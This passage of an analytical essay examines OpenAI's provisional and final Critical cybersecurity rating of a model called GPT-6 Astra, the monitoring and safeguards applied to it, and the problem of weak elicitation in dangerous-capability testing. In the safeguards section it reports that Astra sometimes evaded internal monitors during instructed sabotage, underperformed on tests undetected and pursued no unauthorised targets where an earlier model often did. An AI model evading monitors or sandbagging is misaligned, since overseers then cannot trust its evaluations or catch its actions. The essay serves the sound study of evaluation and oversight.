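The reason is that a model this capable could do serious harm without reaching a customer. Someone might steal it, or it might attack other systems by itself. The break-in at Hugging Face in July had shown that the second danger was real.

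A precautionary Critical rating burdens the developer much more than a precautionary High rating, because the company's own researchers have to stop work or move it somewhere safer. Much of the burden of a High rating falls on legitimate users.

Further testing is also harder to justify at this level, because the expected-cost rule counts any harm that a test might cause. That harm is close to zero for a set of written biology questions, but to find out whether a model is Critical in cybersecurity, testers have to ask it to break into computer systems. They therefore need many of the safeguards before they know whether the model requires them.

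The framework covers slightly more uncertain cases at Critical than at High. OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards if a model appears likely to cross any threshold. At Critical, the framework also requires extra safeguards during development, both for models that have reached that level and for those that "are forecasted to reach" it. Being unable to rule out a level is weaker than forecasting it, so the framework didn't make clear what OpenAI had to do on 7 August.

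### The provisional finding and the Hugging Face response

OpenAI reached its provisional finding after a few days of tests and expert assessments, and published it the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused only the internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet its new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing work on its own model because of cyber risk. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay.

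OpenAI was already tightening its controls because of the Hugging Face incident, and those measures can easily be mistaken for responses to the Astra finding. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), from 18 August, helps to separate the two. Several of the measures concern reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results.

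| | After the Hugging Face incident | After the provisional finding on Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Two weeks without reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Astra work stopped wherever it fell short of the new security requirements |
| Security | Stronger isolation for untrusted code and tighter limits on network access | The strictest level for all work on Astra and all cyber-related work, with encryption of Astra's weights |
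| Monitoring | All reinforcement learning, and all tests involving tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | All use of tools by Astra, for any purpose |

OpenAI gave both the incident and the Astra finding as reasons for one further delay. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which was for future versions of Astra, on hold while it set higher standards for the place where the run would happen. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical, and continued to hold back some smaller experiments.

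In the new monitoring system, simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which review the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the work. This precautionary default for a single alert is stricter than anything the framework requires for a model's overall rating.

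OpenAI estimated that monitoring a model as it runs adds roughly 20% to the compute used to run it, though the figure varied a lot between kinds of work. The company also reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from moving its work into more secure environments. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra projects were still waiting to move, and safety research had priority.

In Astra's system card, OpenAI accepted that the framework required safeguards even for internal use, because of the model's cyber abilities and its ability to act autonomously. OpenAI had argued that GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown enough autonomy to need safeguards against misaligned action, but it didn't repeat that argument for Astra.

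### The evidence that settled it

OpenAI retired the capture-the-flag challenges and CVE-Bench, two of the three tests behind the February rating, because its models had become so good at them that it could no longer learn much from the results.

One replacement was ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the part of a web browser that runs websites' code into working attacks. The model gets five attempts at each of 41 flaws, and one full success earns full marks for that flaw. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tested.

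Astra got a perfect score, but OpenAI suspected that some of the answers were in the model's training data. In one task, Astra failed to build an attack from the flaw it was given. It then used a different published flaw from memory and got full credit. This success is some evidence of Astra's skill, but not evidence that it can attack software through flaws nobody has written about.

OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing far less text. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, which OpenAI began disclosing to the software's maintainers.

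The expert-led tests came closest to the definition of Critical. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra a goal, the source code and ordinary research tools. They supervised it for safety but weren't allowed to offer ideas or steer it away from dead ends. Astra could run up to 64 helper agents at once. Its targets were a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, both hardened against attack.

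After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack that got past the browser's protective barriers. The experts then discovered that the version they had supplied lacked some of the public version's protections, so the result was not fully valid. They asked Astra to attack the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. Astra also found several previously unknown flaws in the operating system and gained full control from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

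These results are much stronger than the usual evidence about dangerous capabilities. In biology, testers have to infer what a novice could do from written questions or slow trials with human participants. The first route to Critical in cybersecurity concerns what the model can do alone to real software, which testers can check by letting it try in a laboratory. A success is very nearly the ability described in the threshold, so this is a true rule-in evaluation. Being able to test the ability this directly also explains how OpenAI could confirm the more severe level in a few weeks after failing to confirm the lower one in biology for over a year.

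### How much "many" requires

The finding doesn't exactly match the framework's definition, which requires exploits in "many" hardened critical systems. OpenAI's experts reported success against two. OpenAI announced the finding in *Path to Astra* (2026) and said it had based the conclusion on its whole investigation. It didn't say how many systems would be enough or clearly state which of the two routes Astra had met, though its description of the model follows the first.

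Outside evidence was a little less clear-cut. The security company Irregular tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included finding previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and a widely used cloud database. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult tier, Elite.

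Astra failed all seven challenges in that tier, but with so few attempts, the result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to 35%. It is therefore only weak evidence that such targets were beyond Astra. The test conditions also differed, since OpenAI gave the model web access and a large team of helpers, while Irregular kept it off the public internet. Still, a sceptic could fairly argue that one browser and one operating system don't amount to "many" critical systems, particularly when Astra broke none of the fully hardened targets in independent testing.

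Irregular's results supported OpenAI's conclusion more strongly on the second route. Astra solved 9 of 10 long, multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Seven months earlier, GPT-5.3-Codex had completed none of Irregular's scenarios.

OpenAI's decision seems right to me on this evidence only if the threshold is read for its purpose and not word by word.

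A model that can break a current browser and operating system without guidance is dangerous enough to need protection during development, regardless of how many "many" means. Waiting for more examples would have meant running more hazardous tests.

### The British test in December

Stronger outside support came three months after the release. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy contained no weak path for models to find, and it followed many of the practices that professional defenders recommend.

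AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models compromised the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026) gives the details in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
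| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

With eleven successes in eleven runs, the true success rate could be as low as 76% at 95% confidence, which is still high. The models also built and repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its networks before. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's view that both models were Critical.

This evidence bears mainly on the second route, an attack from start to finish on a hardened target. It has weaknesses, since a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended and nobody was defending the network. AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do rather than what the public can get from them.

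### Releasing a Critical model

OpenAI announced on the same day that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. So by its own account, OpenAI never had a model that it had found to be Critical but had not adequately safeguarded, which is the situation the framework's halt was meant for.

Outsiders can't easily check whether the safeguards are sufficient. Version 2 of the framework gives examples of safeguards that meet the High standard but leaves the Critical standard to be specified later. OpenAI described Astra's protections in some detail, but outsiders had no standard set in advance to compare them with. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on whether safeguards are sufficient, as it does for capability ratings.

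The protections were stronger than those for earlier models. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later. It also gave the public version a monitor that can automatically stop the model if it seems to be acting without authorisation. OpenAI warned that the monitor would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

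OpenAI tested whether Astra might repeat the Hugging Face incident by giving it extremely difficult hacking tasks and leaving tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

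The monitoring also has a weakness, because it depends partly on reading the model's written reasoning, and Astra controls this reasoning better than its predecessor did. When AISI told the models to follow a constraint on their reasoning, Astra complied in 93% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48%. When OpenAI instructed Astra to carry out certain sabotage tasks, it could sometimes get past the company's internal monitors, and it could also deliberately underperform on tests without being detected. OpenAI saw this behaviour mainly when it told the model to evade monitoring, but it still makes the monitor a less dependable second line of defence.

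### Biology and AI research

In the same system card, OpenAI kept Astra at High in biology as a precaution and found that it was below High in AI self-improvement.

OpenAI also had to show that Astra wasn't Critical in biology. That level covers models that can help an expert create a dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process without human intervention. OpenAI used four tests of biological prediction, and Astra fell short of the indicative threshold on all of them. It came closest on a test of how well altered versions of a virus used in gene therapy would assemble, where it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. That was no improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 0.529.

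Three of the four tests were new, and OpenAI acknowledged that setting thresholds for them was difficult. It based the thresholds partly on a survey of 14 outside experts and called them preliminary. OpenAI has begun planning safeguards for future models that might cross this threshold and has held a two-day workshop with 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders.

OpenAI rates a model High in AI self-improvement if it helps the company's researchers as much as a very capable mid-career engineer assisting each of them would have in 2024. OpenAI tested Astra on 41 real bugs from its own research, which had taken experienced staff hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to 32 of the 41, which OpenAI said was below its indicative threshold. Because there were so few bugs, the 95% interval is about 63% to 88%, so the result would be in doubt if the threshold were only slightly above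 the score. Debugging is also only part of the job described in the High threshold.

### The rewrite that hasn't appeared

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework again before any of its models reached Critical. It had not done so when it found Astra to be Critical, so it was still using the definition from version 2.

OpenAI said on 18 August that it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards across training and release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described this as a rewrite already in progress. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by early December 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) had issued a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company meets legal requirements and leaves the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November,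 describes the company's safeguards.

The written rule for borderline results is therefore the same as before Astra. It doesn't clearly require Critical safeguards when OpenAI can't rule out that a model has reached the Critical level. OpenAI applied many of them to Astra anyway, but it could decide differently next time without breaking the rule. It would be under more pressure to do so if the doubt held up its research for months.

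OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, is the clearest indication of what might change. In it, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, ideally a full safety case like those used in aviation and nuclear power. The requirement would apply whether or not a model had crossed a threshold, so a borderline score would no longer decide whether OpenAI had to document safety before continuing training. For now, OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and says it is working on a framework to turn these practices into rules.

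## Weak elicitation: do the rules work when tests miss what a model can do?

A precautionary default only works when a developer sees a worrying result, as developers did in the cases so far. If testers fail to bring out a model's full ability, a dangerous model can score low enough to seem safe, and the developer never sees a borderline result that would trigger the default.

Suppose a developer treats any score under 50% on a set of hacking tasks as ruling out danger, and a model scores 40%. The developer records a clear pass and releases the model with ordinary safeguards. An attacker then connects the model to better tools, which raise its performance by 15 points to 55%. The developer would have applied stricter safeguards if its testers had seen that result.

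A large enough safety buffer would have worked. A developer that acted at 35% would have caught this model, but one that acted at 45% would have missed it. To choose the right buffer, a developer needs to know roughly how many points its testers are missing.

As written, Anthropic's 2025 policy was less vulnerable to weak elicitation than Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's frameworks, because a low score from a faulty test didn't count as evidence of safety. But Anthropic's own staff decided whether a test was faulty.

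A model might also deliberately do worse on a test than it could, which would hide its ability in the same way.

### What Anthropic admitted in 2024

In its October 2024 review of its policy's first year, Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had "lacked some basic elicitation techniques". Its examples were chain-of-thought prompting, where testers ask the model to reason step by step before it answers, and best-of-N sampling, where the model answers the same question several times and testers keep the best answer. Anthropic believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low, and said it was now tracking such gaps systematically.

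Anthropic described the problem more mildly in its official announcement than one of its employees did. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the company wrote that it might have got "slightly better model performance" from the standard techniques. In the discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger wrote that there had been "significant under-elicitation", but that the models were far enough from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take them across.

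Hubinger's defence is reasonable for the models of 2024, but it gets weaker as models improve because it depends on a large distance to the threshold. By May 2025, Anthropic could not say that Claude Opus 4 was far from the weapons threshold, and a gap between measured and actual capability that was harmless a year earlier could have changed the decision. The defence is also slightly circular, since testers judge the distance to a threshold partly from the scores that weak elicitation has lowered.

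According to the same review, Anthropic finished its most recent round of tests three days late because its teams were using the time to improve elicitation. It counted the delay as a failure to meet the full letter of its policy. Under the old rules, a team that handed in weaker tests on time would have had no delay to report, and outsiders would not have known the tests were weaker.

### When the helpful-only model scores lower

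A helpful-only model does not always mark the upper limit of what the released version can do. On one of the two long virology tasks in the Claude 4 system card, Anthropic found that the released models did better than their helpful-only versions.

Opus 4 scored 0.83 on this task, above the 80% threshold that was supposed to rule a model in. If Anthropic had tested only the helpful-only version, it would have reported a lower score while following what most people consider good practice. The helpful-only version probably scored lower because such models are trained somewhat differently, which can make them weaker in ways unrelated to refusals.

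Anthropic's practice of testing several versions of a model and using the highest score guards against this. When Sonnet 4 refused part of the other virology task, Anthropic used results from a helpful-only version for that part.

### Gains measured in training compute

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to estimate how much testers might miss. They collected techniques that people apply to a model after its main training, and asked how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. If a model trained with compute *C* and helped by a technique performs as well as an unaided model trained with *C*′, the technique's compute-equivalent gain is *C*′/*C*. A gain of 5 means that the technique improves performance as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would,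 at least on that test.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | More than 9 on many tests | About 10 times as much |
| An agent that searches through possible solutions | More than 10 on a programming test | About 80 times as much |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | More than 26 on a maths test | About 200 times as much |

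The techniques in the top and bottom rows closely resemble the two that some of Anthropic's tests lacked. Anthropic's policy at the time aimed for a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the warning score and dangerous capability. With a technique that has a gain of 9, a model just under the warning score would perform like one trained with nine times the compute, which exceeds the buffer.

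That comparison probably makes the problem look worse than it was. Davidson and colleagues relied entirely on results from other papers, whose authors had reason to choose tests that favored their techniques. For chain-of-thought prompting, they compared two sizes of the same model, and the larger one had been trained on too little data for its size, which inflated the estimate. When they used a different family of models, the gain was much lower. Many of the techniques also help only in a narrow area. For example, teaching a model to use a calculator improves little besides its arithmetic.

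The figures are also old. Current models reason at length without being asked, so forgetting to ask for step-by-step reasoning lowers their scores much less than it did in 2023. But two of the practical conclusions from Davidson and colleagues have held up. They argued that testers should use the best techniques available and still treat the result as a lower bound, because someone may find a better one after the model's release. They also noted that these techniques usually take less than 1% of the compute used to train the model, so many people who could never train a frontier model can improve one.

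### How far larger budgets raise scores

More recent research has focused on a simpler limit, how much work testers let a model do before stopping it. They usually set this limit in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five public benchmarks, allowing them much more inference compute than usual. When a model's earlier work no longer fit in its context window, the software replaced the oldest parts with a summary. The model could submit an answer, think again and resubmit up to 999 times. Each model attempted every task five times with feedback on whether its answers were right and five times without.

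| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Expanded budget (tokens) | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
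| HealthBench (clinical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The 15 points in the invented example are therefore on the high side for an average but quite possible for a single model, because gains on the top two benchmarks varied by 10 points or more around the average. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems.

The gains on the software benchmarks were small partly because the starting budgets were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later summary of the same line of work, reports a rise of about 25% on software tasks when the budget goes from 1 million to 10 million tokens. So a developer that tested at 1 million tokens would have missed a lot on the same benchmarks where testing at 7 million missed almost nothing.

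On HealthBench, by contrast, the models stopped improving even within the small budget typically used. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work. A model writing a cyberattack can run it and see whether it works, but a model advising a novice in a laboratory gets little or no feedback. If AISI is right, token budgets matter a lot for cybersecurity thresholds and perhaps less for biological ones. The conclusion about biology is a guess, because none of these benchmarks tests knowledge of weapons.

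The evidence is strongest in cybersecurity. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported joint work with Irregular in which AISI let models use up to 50 million tokens on each attempt. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the first 10 million tokens. In the study by McFadyen and colleagues, all ten models tested on AISI's hacking challenges were still improving when they reached the 50-million-token limit, so even these scores understate what the models could do.

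A fixed token budget also cuts off the longest tasks first, and those tend to be the closest to a real attack. AISI found that the tokens a model needs for a task rise roughly in line with the time the task would take a skilled person. One of AISI's simulated networks would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into, and no model managed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

AISI also estimated the longest hacking task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the best models complete 80% of the time. The estimate was roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and roughly 14 hours with 50 million. AISI's earlier estimates of how fast these abilities were growing used the smaller budget. With the larger budget, the growth trend for the past year's models was about 60% steeper. Newer models make better use of extra tokens, so a developer that keeps the same budget will underestimate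 each new model's abilities by more than the last.

So far, cost is not a good reason to keep token budgets small. AISI paid about $10 on average for an attempt with a 50-million-token limit, and never more than $60. At $10 each, five attempts at each of 71 hacking challenges would cost about $3,550. Larger budgets quickly become expensive, because each further gain of about the same number of points requires doubling the budget again.

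### Whether better software around the model matters as much

Testers also have to choose a scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools, feeds it the results and signals when it should continue. The evidence on scaffolds is less consistent.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on 139 general-assistant questions that require a model to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. One scaffold was a simple loop in which the model acts, looks at the result and acts again. The other two made the model plan first, and one of those also added a reviewer. Starace registered predictions in advance and ran five models three times on each question.

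The largest difference was for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, where its best scaffold beat its worst by 28 points. That figure excludes runs that failed because of a software fault, and counting them as wrong answers reduces the difference to 14 points. For GPT-5.5, the difference was only 4 to 6 points. These results contradicted Starace's expectation that the strongest models would be the least sensitive to the choice of scaffold.

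The simple scaffold also had a different set of tools, so the 28 points don't measure the effect of planning alone. Starace also switched off the models' extended reasoning to save money, which a serious tester for dangerous capabilities wouldn't do. But whether the loop or the tools made the difference hardly matters for judging a safety test, since a developer could get either wrong.

By contrast, METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that neither Claude Code with Opus 4.5 nor Codex with GPT-5 did significantly better than METR's own general-purpose scaffolds. Many people had assumed that METR was underestimating models by not using these products, which Anthropic and OpenAI sell to programmers. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code had an almost exactly even chance of scoring higher than METR's scaffold, and raising its token budget from 8 million to 32 million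 barely changed the result. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* also found modest differences, with success rates on programming tasks varying by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds.

These findings are compatible if most of the gain comes from fixing a poor set-up. METR had already put work into its scaffolds and gave its models millions of tokens, so it had less left to gain. Starace's simple loop was a default that nobody had tuned for the models in the study. A developer therefore can't add a standard allowance from the literature, such as 15 points, to every score. It has to find out how much its own test misses by trying to beat its own result.

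### What critics found in the developers' reports

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a June 2025 critique by AI Lab Watch, argues that developers often don't try hard enough to elicit what their models can do. In its most striking example, Anthropic reported scores of 0.21 for one version of Claude Sonnet and 0.24 for the next on a subset of AI research tasks. METR had earlier got 0.51 from the older version on the same subset. The gap between the two testers' scores for the older version was ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two versions. Anthropic did warn that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's, but AI Lab Watch criticized it for not explaining why.

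Google DeepMind initially gave its model a single attempt at its only test of AI research ability and reported a score of about 0.15. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. In a third case, outside researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation and raised the score on one set from 5% to 100%. Meta was right that its model wasn't dangerous, according to the critique, but its test couldn't support that conclusion.

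Allowing a model the most attempts isn't always the right way to test it. A model that solves a task 15% of the time has a 73% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts. The 73% figure is the better measure of the danger if the attacker can tell which attempt worked, as with a program that either opens a door or doesn't. Otherwise, the danger is closer to 15%. Similarly, when McFadyen and colleagues scored only a model's first or last answer instead of its best one, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on the clinical questions, where models sometimes replaced a good answer with a worse one.

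The critique calls its own examples cherry-picked, because developers publish too little for a systematic analysis. The examples therefore don't show how common such large gaps are, but the lack of published detail supports the critique's complaint about secrecy. So does a more systematic comparison. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three reports against the STREAM reporting standard. For its best-documented test, the Claude Opus 4 report at least partly met 11 of the 23 criteria that applied. The OpenAI o3 report met 11 of 20 for one test but only 8 of 22 for another, and the Gemini 2.5 Pro report never met more than 5 of 19. Yet 16 of the standard's 23 criteria were each met in some form by at least one of the three reports, so developers can evidently publish most of what the standard asks for.

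### What developers do about it

Developers know about this problem and try to counter it in several ways. Anthropic used helpful-only models and gave Opus 4 search tools and specialised biology software. Its testers also studied the model's failures and rewrote their prompts to fix them. OpenAI's framework includes fine-tuning a model for the dangerous task and connecting it to the tools that will help it most. Under the framework, the resources OpenAI puts into this work should reflect those available to the attackers it is worried about. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades such policies, gave OpenAI 75% on this point. It recommended that OpenAI state what resources it assumes attackers have and how much compute it spends on fine-tuning.

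Matching the attacker is a good principle, and it answers the worry that testers could keep improving a score indefinitely. Almost anyone can afford an attack that takes a model $10 of computing, while one that takes $1 million is relevant to a threshold about governments but not to one about lone amateurs. However, computing gets cheaper, so an attack that an amateur can't afford when a model is tested may be affordable a year or two later.

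Outside testers are another defence against weak elicitation, because they bring their own tools and have no product to sell. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* names AISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and METR among the organisations that have tested its models. METR also tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026). The METR score of 0.51 shows how useful a second tester can be.

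But outside evaluators often depend on the developer for some of their information. When METR judged that further development of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would pose low risk in the areas it had studied, it relied on its own tests, the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI's assertions about elicitation and other matters. METR was open about this. If OpenAI had missed a way to get more out of the model, METR might have made the same mistake.

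The last defence is a safety margin, which Hubinger relied on in 2024. Only a margin protects against elicitation techniques that nobody has thought of yet. Since Anthropic dropped its sixfold buffer, developers have been less willing to put a number on the margin than on any other defence.

### The European code

The European Union has turned some of this into regulation. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has a safety chapter for the most capable models, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it.

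The code's signatories agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises the risk of underestimating a model, for example by adjusting its tools, scaffold and computing budget or by fine-tuning it. Their elicitation must at least match what realistic attackers could do. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must include a safety margin that accounts for several uncertainties, including under-elicitation. In principle, this margin covers the case that a precautionary default misses, because it applies to every result, not only those that look borderline.

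However, the code requires an appropriate margin without specifying its size. In the invented example, a developer could defend a 5-point margin as appropriate and still release the model that scored 40%. What counts as "state of the art" also changes over time, and the leading developers largely set that standard themselves.

Signing is voluntary, and breaking the code isn't an offence in itself. The legal duties come from the EU's AI Act. A company can follow the code to show that it complies with the Act, but otherwise has to show this in some other way. The European Commission enforces the Act through its AI Office. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk and restrict a model's sale. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these powers.

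The AI Office's power to test models is probably more useful against weak elicitation than its power to fine developers. A regulator reading a developer's report sees the same low score as everyone else, perhaps with more detail about how the developer got it. Somebody has to rerun the test with better elicitation to show that the score should have been higher. If the AI Office can do this with its own staff or outside testers, developers have a good reason to find the higher score first. If it mostly reads documents, it will have to rely on the developer's own figure for the margin.

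There is also a gap in the set of models the rules cover. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Letting a smaller model work for longer can produce much better results without changing the number of operations used to train it.

### Before trusting a "ruled out" claim

The most informative thing a developer can publish is how the score changed as testers spent more tokens. Suppose the threshold is 50%, and a model scores 30% with 1 million tokens, 35% with 2 million and 40% with 4 million. The score rises 5 points with each doubling, so at that rate it would reach the threshold at 16 million tokens, which is well within what AISI spends on a routine test. Reporting only the final 40% would hide this. If the scores had been 39%, 40% and 40%, the same final score would be much stronger evidence that the model is below the threshold.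 METR (2026) similarly says that a raw score is fine when extra spending hardly changes it, but that otherwise the measure has to take spending into account.

A reader should then check whether the budget, tools and number of attempts match those available to the relevant attacker. It also helps to know which versions of the model the developer tested, and whether it reported the highest score among them or an average.

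Testers also need to read the failed runs. When METR looked into runs that had gone unexpectedly badly, it found that its scoring software had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. The checklist in AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* includes finding and fixing such obvious failures, running a pilot, setting a proper baseline and trying every prompting technique that might help. If a report gives a low score without saying why the model failed, readers can't rule out a fault in the test.

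The distance between a score and the line also matters, and it should be compared with the largest improvement anyone has obtained on a similar test. If a change of scaffold has moved scores on such tasks by 14 points, a score 10 points below the line is weak evidence that the model can't reach it, and a score 40 points below is much stronger evidence. It also helps to know whether an outside group got a similar result with its own tools, and whether that group had to rely on the developer's claims for anything important.

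Finally, a "ruled out" claim goes out of date. People keep finding better ways to use a model after its release, and if its weights are public or stolen, they can also fine-tune it. A reader should check when the developer last tested the model in full and what would make the developer test it again.
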